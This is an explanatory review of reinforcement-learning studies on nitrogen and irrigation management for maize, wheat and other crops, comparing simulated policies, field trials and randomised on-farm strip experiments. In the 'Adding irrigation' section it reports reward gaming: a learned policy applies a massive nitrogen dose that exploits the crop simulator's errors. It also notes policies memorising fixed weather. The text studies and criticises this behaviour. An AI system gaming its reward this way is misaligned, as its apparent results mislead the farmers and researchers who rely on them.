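In *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations*, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2022) trained programs in DSSAT, a widely used simulator that calculates how a crop and its soil respond to weather and management. DSSAT normally needs the whole season's fertiliser plan in advance, but an interface called Gym-DSSAT lets a program read the state of the simulated field each day and decide what to apply. Wu and colleagues let the programs apply 0, 40, 80, 120 or 160 kg of nitrogen per hectare on any day, and trained them with deep Q-learning for 1,200 simulated seasons.

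The simulations covered Ames, Iowa, under 1999 conditions and Gainesville, Florida, under 1982 conditions. Neither field was irrigated, which is normal in Iowa but amounts to a severe drought for maize in Florida. The baseline was a standard practice of applying all the nitrogen when the plants have five leaves.

In Iowa, the learned policy produced about 21,710 kg of plant weight per hectare with 240 kg of nitrogen. The best standard amount, 280 kg, produced the same weight, and the policy's total reward was only 0.2 per cent higher. In Florida, the policy applied 80 kg of nitrogen and produced 6,311 kg of plant weight. Applying the same amount at the five-leaf stage produced 4,673 kg, and almost twice as much nitrate leached away.

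The Florida result shows how much timing can matter, but the comparison favours the program. Wu and colleagues kept the weather fixed at each site and gave the program the number of days that had passed, so over 1,200 repetitions it could learn to avoid applying fertiliser just before that season's heavy rain. The standard practice has to work in future years, whose weather can't be known in advance.

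The program also received 28 measurements, including nitrate leaching and the plants' nitrogen uptake, which farmers can't easily observe. When it received only ten measurements that farmers could obtain, its final yield in Florida dropped by 28 per cent, to slightly less than standard practice achieved with the same 80 kg.

### Adding irrigation

The same research group then added irrigation in *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which again simulated Florida in 1982 and also Zaragoza, Spain, in 1995. The comparison policy for Florida came from a maize production guide written by experts. It applies 360 kg of nitrogen per hectare in four doses and irrigates more often as the plants grow. The policy for Zaragoza came from surveys of local farmers, who apply 250 kg per hectare in three doses and irrigate every three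 days.

The table compares these policies with those the program learned when its reward was profit (the value of the maize minus the cost of nitrogen and water).

| Site and policy | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Irrigation (mm) | Yield (kg/ha) | Profit ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, guide | 360 | 394 | 10,772 | 984 |
| Florida, learned | 200 | 120 | 10,852 | 1,425 |
| Zaragoza, survey | 250 | 752 | 10,990 | 712 |
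| Zaragoza, learned | 240 | 330 | 10,477 | 1,103 |

Profit rose by 45 per cent in Florida and 55 per cent in Zaragoza. Nitrate leaching in Florida fell from 213 to 36 kg per hectare, which would be a large environmental benefit if it happened in a real field.

Most of the extra profit came from saving water. In Florida, water accounts for $301 of the $441 gain, nitrogen for $126 and the higher yield for $13. In Zaragoza, the water saving was $464, more than the total gain, because a lower yield offset part of it. The result depends heavily on the assumed water price of $1.10 per hectare for each millimetre. When Tao and colleagues trained policies with free water, the gains were only 14 per cent over the guide and 2 per cent over the survey.

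Another test set the price of nitrogen to zero. The Florida program then applied 19,920 kg per hectare, 55 times the amount in the guide, and 6,205 kg of nitrate leached away. Neither the fertiliser nor the pollution reduced its reward. The simulator still predicted a normal yield of 10,865 kg, although so much fertiliser would almost certainly kill a real crop. Developers fit crop simulators to field experiments that use ordinary amounts of fertiliser, so a program can exploit the simulator's errors at extreme amounts, just as it can exploit errors about actions that are rare in a log.

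### Copying a policy that sees more

A farm can't use a policy that requires daily measurements of nitrate leaching. Tao and colleagues therefore narrowed the 28 measurements to 12 that a farmer could get from weather reports, a soil moisture meter or a look at the plants. When they trained a program directly on these 12, every version learned to apply no nitrogen or water.

They solved this with behavioural cloning. First, they ran the policy that sees everything and recorded its decisions. Then they trained a second network to make the same decisions from the 12 measurements alone, by minimising

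$$\sum_{(s,a)}\big\|\pi(s^{o})-a\big\|$$

Here s is the full state of the simulated field, a is the first policy's decision, and s^o is the part of the state that a farmer can observe. The copy earned $1,408 per hectare in Florida, about 1 per cent less than the original. In Zaragoza it did slightly better than the original.

Like the clone of the doctors on the invented ward, the maize clone lacks information that the original policy used, but it hardly needed that information in this test. Each site had only one season of weather, so the original policy made the same decisions on the same dates in every run, and the clone could get nearly all of them right by learning the dates. In a new season, the right decision may depend on how much nitrate the rain has washed away, and the test doesn't show whether the clone's 12 measurements are enough to work that out.

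Tao and colleagues tested the copy with inaccurate measurements. When several measurements had realistic errors at once, average profit fell to $1,185, still above the guide's $984. But the standard deviation over 400 runs was $422, so the copy probably did worse than the guide in many of them. Temperature errors of up to two degrees caused most of the loss. The actual weather was still that of 1982, so these runs provide little evidence of how the policy would perform in a different year.

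### Why the programs didn't learn from farms

The programs in the two maize studies learned by trial and error in a simulator, and the clone copied another program, so neither study is offline reinforcement learning from human records. The guide and the survey served only as comparisons. Simão and colleagues name crop management as a field where the logging policy is often unknown, but these studies had no farm log.

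Wu and colleagues explain that training needs far too many trials to run in real fields. One field would take 1,200 years to provide as many seasons as their program used. Using 1,200 fields in the same district would take only a year, but they would all have that year's weather.

Old farm records would avoid the wait, but they are hard to get. They are usually held by farmers or the companies that supply their machines and software, who have commercial reasons not to share them. *WOFOSTGym* (Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern, 2025) describes existing agricultural data as inaccessible or needing a lot of work to handle missing values. *Current applications and potential future directions of reinforcement learning-based Digital Twins* (Goldenits, Mallinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that limited data and the serious consequences of mistakes have held back reinforcement learning in crop management.

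Even complete records might contain little variety. If every maize farm in a Florida district followed the guide, the log would have thousands of fields with 360 kg of nitrogen and none with the 200 kg that the learned policy chose, so nobody could use it to evaluate that policy.

When farmers vary the amount of nitrogen, they usually have a reason, and the records may not include it. Suppose a farmer has 20 fields, half with good soil and half with poor, and gives most of the poor ones extra nitrogen to compensate. The log contains the nitrogen and the yield but not the soil quality.

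| | Fields with 100 kg | Average yield (t/ha) | Fields with 200 kg | Average yield (t/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor soil | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Good soil | 8 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| All | 10 | 8.0 | 10 | 6.8 |

The extra nitrogen raises the yield by two tonnes on poor soil and one tonne on good soil. But in the log, the fields that received it yielded 1.2 tonnes less than the others. A program trained on this log would give every field 100 kg, and the average yield would fall from 7.4 tonnes to 6.5. Here the hidden confounder is soil rather than severity. If the farmer gave the most nitrogen to the best land instead, nitrogen would look more effective than it is.

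Soil is easier to measure than a doctor's impression of a patient. AHDB's *Testing smarter nitrogen approaches at Strategic Cereal Farms* describes an English farm that used scans of the soil's electrical conductivity and 12 years of yield maps to divide fields into seven zones. The most profitable amount of nitrogen varied by almost 80 kg per hectare within a single wheat field. A log with one soil type and one yield per field would miss this variation. Soil scans also don't record why a farmer skipped a dose, such as the ground being too wet for the tractor or the money having run out.

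### Simulated logs and other years' weather

Solow and colleagues' simulator, WOFOSTGym, can produce offline datasets for 25 crops. The decisions in these datasets come from trained programs or from simple rules, such as irrigating whenever soil moisture falls below a set level. Researchers therefore know the logging policy exactly, and can check an estimate of a new policy's value by running that policy in the simulator. This is useful for testing algorithms, but it doesn't reproduce the difficulty of real farm logs, where people made decisions for reasons they didn't record.

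Solow and colleagues trained three imitation methods on 100 simulated barley seasons managed by an expert program that never exceeded its strict limits on fertiliser and water. Behavioural cloning matched the program's decisions most closely and had a similar yield, but broke the limits on an average of 0.33 days per season. The other two methods had much lower yields and broke the limits more often. Standard reinforcement learning beat a simple fertiliser and water schedule for wheat, but not for jujube trees over three seasons.

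Tests on wheat show better how learned policies perform in unfamiliar weather. *CropGym* (2021) introduced a simulated wheat field in which a learned policy earned a higher reward than the alternatives in three of four test years. In *Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency with constrained reinforcement learning* (2025), Baja, Kallenberg and colleagues used a newer version of CropGym to simulate a site in the Netherlands. They trained a policy on randomly generated weather and tested it on 39 years of real weather. The reward favoured high yields only if the crop used nitrogen efficiently and left little of it behind.

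The learned policy typically used 190 kg of nitrogen per hectare, compared with 220 kg under standard practice. The nitrogen surplus, the amount supplied minus the amount in the harvested grain, was about 27 kg lower. Yield fell by 0.15 tonnes from about 9.6, and profit was about the same. The policy did less well on soils with a different texture from the one it had trained on.

These results are much more modest than the 45 and 55 per cent gains for maize, and probably more realistic. The wheat had no irrigation, so the program couldn't save money on water, and it was tested on years that were not in its training data. Standard practice was also hard to beat because its nitrogen rate suited the site well. Even a policy with perfect knowledge of each year's weather made no more profit than standard practice, though it was designed for efficient nitrogen use rather than profit. Another version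 of the program, aimed at profit, typically used 290 kg of nitrogen and also made no more than standard practice. In this simulation, learning reduced pollution while keeping income about the same.

In *Closing the Gap to the Oracle*, Schuetze, Kunze and Grové (2026) made a similar comparison for irrigation with limited water. Their program reached about 93.5 per cent of the yield possible with perfect knowledge of the weather. Researchers can use such a benchmark to estimate how much a better policy could still gain, but only within the simulator.

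### From the simulator to the field

Neither maize policy had been tested in a real field when Wu, Tao and their colleagues published their results, so nobody could measure how much of the simulated gain would carry over to real crops. Tao and colleagues planned field experiments.

Solow and colleagues adjusted their crop simulator to records of grapevines, and for ten varieties the predicted dates were typically wrong by about four days for bud break and flowering and seven days for the start of ripening. A policy that relied on these dates to wait for a growth stage could act several days too early or too late. But a fertiliser policy depends more on how the yield responds to nitrogen, which a simulator can get wrong even if it predicts flowering accurately. *To Measure or Not* (2025) adds that modern crop simulators leave out pests and diseases, which can ruin a harvest however well the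 farmer times the fertiliser.

Correcting the simulator during the season can reduce such errors. *Interoperable agricultural digital twins with reinforcement learning intelligence* (Kallenberg, Baja and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for wheat and apples. For wheat, the system compares the simulated crop with measurements of leaf area and growth stage, adjusts the simulator to match, and passes the corrected state to a program trained in simulation, which recommends a dose. In *AI in farming is useful for looking ahead 50 years* (March 2025), WUR announced that wheat trials would start in Lithuania that April as part of the same project. Results from an earlier test in Spain were not yet available.

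Irrigation is easier to test because a sensor shows within hours how wet the soil is. Ding and Du (2024), in *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency Using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field*, let a learned policy water six almond trees for 15 days. It used up to 9.52 per cent less water than a common irrigation method. The trial was long enough to measure water use but too short to show whether the trees would produce fewer nuts. UC Merced's *AI-Powered Irrigation System Offers Opportunities for Communications as well as Farming* (2025) describes a later test in a Californian almond orchard, where an AI system ran one plot and another was watered in the usual way. With only one plot for each method, a difference in soil could be mistaken for an effect of the system.

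Greenhouses remove much of the uncertainty about weather, and Solow and colleagues note that reinforcement learning for growing crops has mostly been used in practice in controlled settings like these. HortiDaily's *Using a reinforcement learning algorithm to aid greenhouse irrigation* summarises 2025 work on a controller that lets the soil get nearly as dry as the plants can tolerate. This controller used less water than a timer or a controller that switches on and off according to soil moisture. Good results in a greenhouse are weak evidence about an open maize field, where a storm can arrive the day after irrigation.

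### Randomising strips within a field

Farmers can create much better records at low cost by varying the treatment at random within a field. *Leveraging digital agriculture for on-farm testing of technologies* (Puntel, Thompson and Mieno, 2024) describes 80 such trials on commercial maize and wheat farms between 2020 and 2022. Each trial used field-length strips to compare the farmer's usual practice with a new method, such as a tool that sets the nitrogen rate from satellite images or a crop model. Small blocks with different amounts of nitrogen showed how the yield response varied across the field.

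The researchers loaded the plan into the controller that already adjusts the farmer's fertiliser spreader, so the farmer could apply the treatments while driving across the field as usual. The farmer's machines recorded how much fertiliser went where and how much each part of the field yielded. The project paid farmers to cover the costs and risks. The team set up 98 per cent of the experiments and could estimate how yield responded to nitrogen in more than 70 per cent of them.

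As in Oralytics, random assignment supplies the logging probabilities. If a computer gives each strip either 160 or 200 kg of nitrogen with equal chances, the probability is 0.5 whatever the farmer thinks of the soil. If the farmer with 20 fields had assigned 100 or 200 kg at random in the same way, the average yields would have been close to the true figures of 6.5 and 8 tonnes, even with no record of the soil.

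Comparing strips also takes less data, because neighbouring strips have similar soil and the same weather. If yields varied by 0.3 tonnes between strips, rather than a tonne between fields, detecting the $10 difference from the earlier example would take about 360 strips at each rate instead of 4,000 fields. Thirty fields with 12 strips at each rate would be enough. Under the same assumptions, a strip that gets 40 kg too much or too little nitrogen loses only about $10 to $17 per hectare, so such an experiment is much easier to justify than withholding a treatment from patients.

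The options that the analyst wants to compare must be the ones assigned at random. In the trials that Puntel and colleagues describe, farmers chose which new method to test. A quarter of them had never applied nitrogen during the growing season, and these farmers were more open to testing improved fertilisers than tools for adjusting doses in season. A difference in results between methods across farms could therefore reflect differences between the farmers who chose them. Comparing strips within a field avoids this problem.

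Testing a whole policy takes more strips than testing one dose. With three applications and two possible amounts each time, only about one strip in eight would match a given policy throughout. Weather is the harder problem, because all the strips in a field go through the same summer. A hundred strips can show accurately what an extra dose did in a wet year, but the farmer also needs to know what it does in a dry one, so the trials must run for several years or cover regions with different weather.
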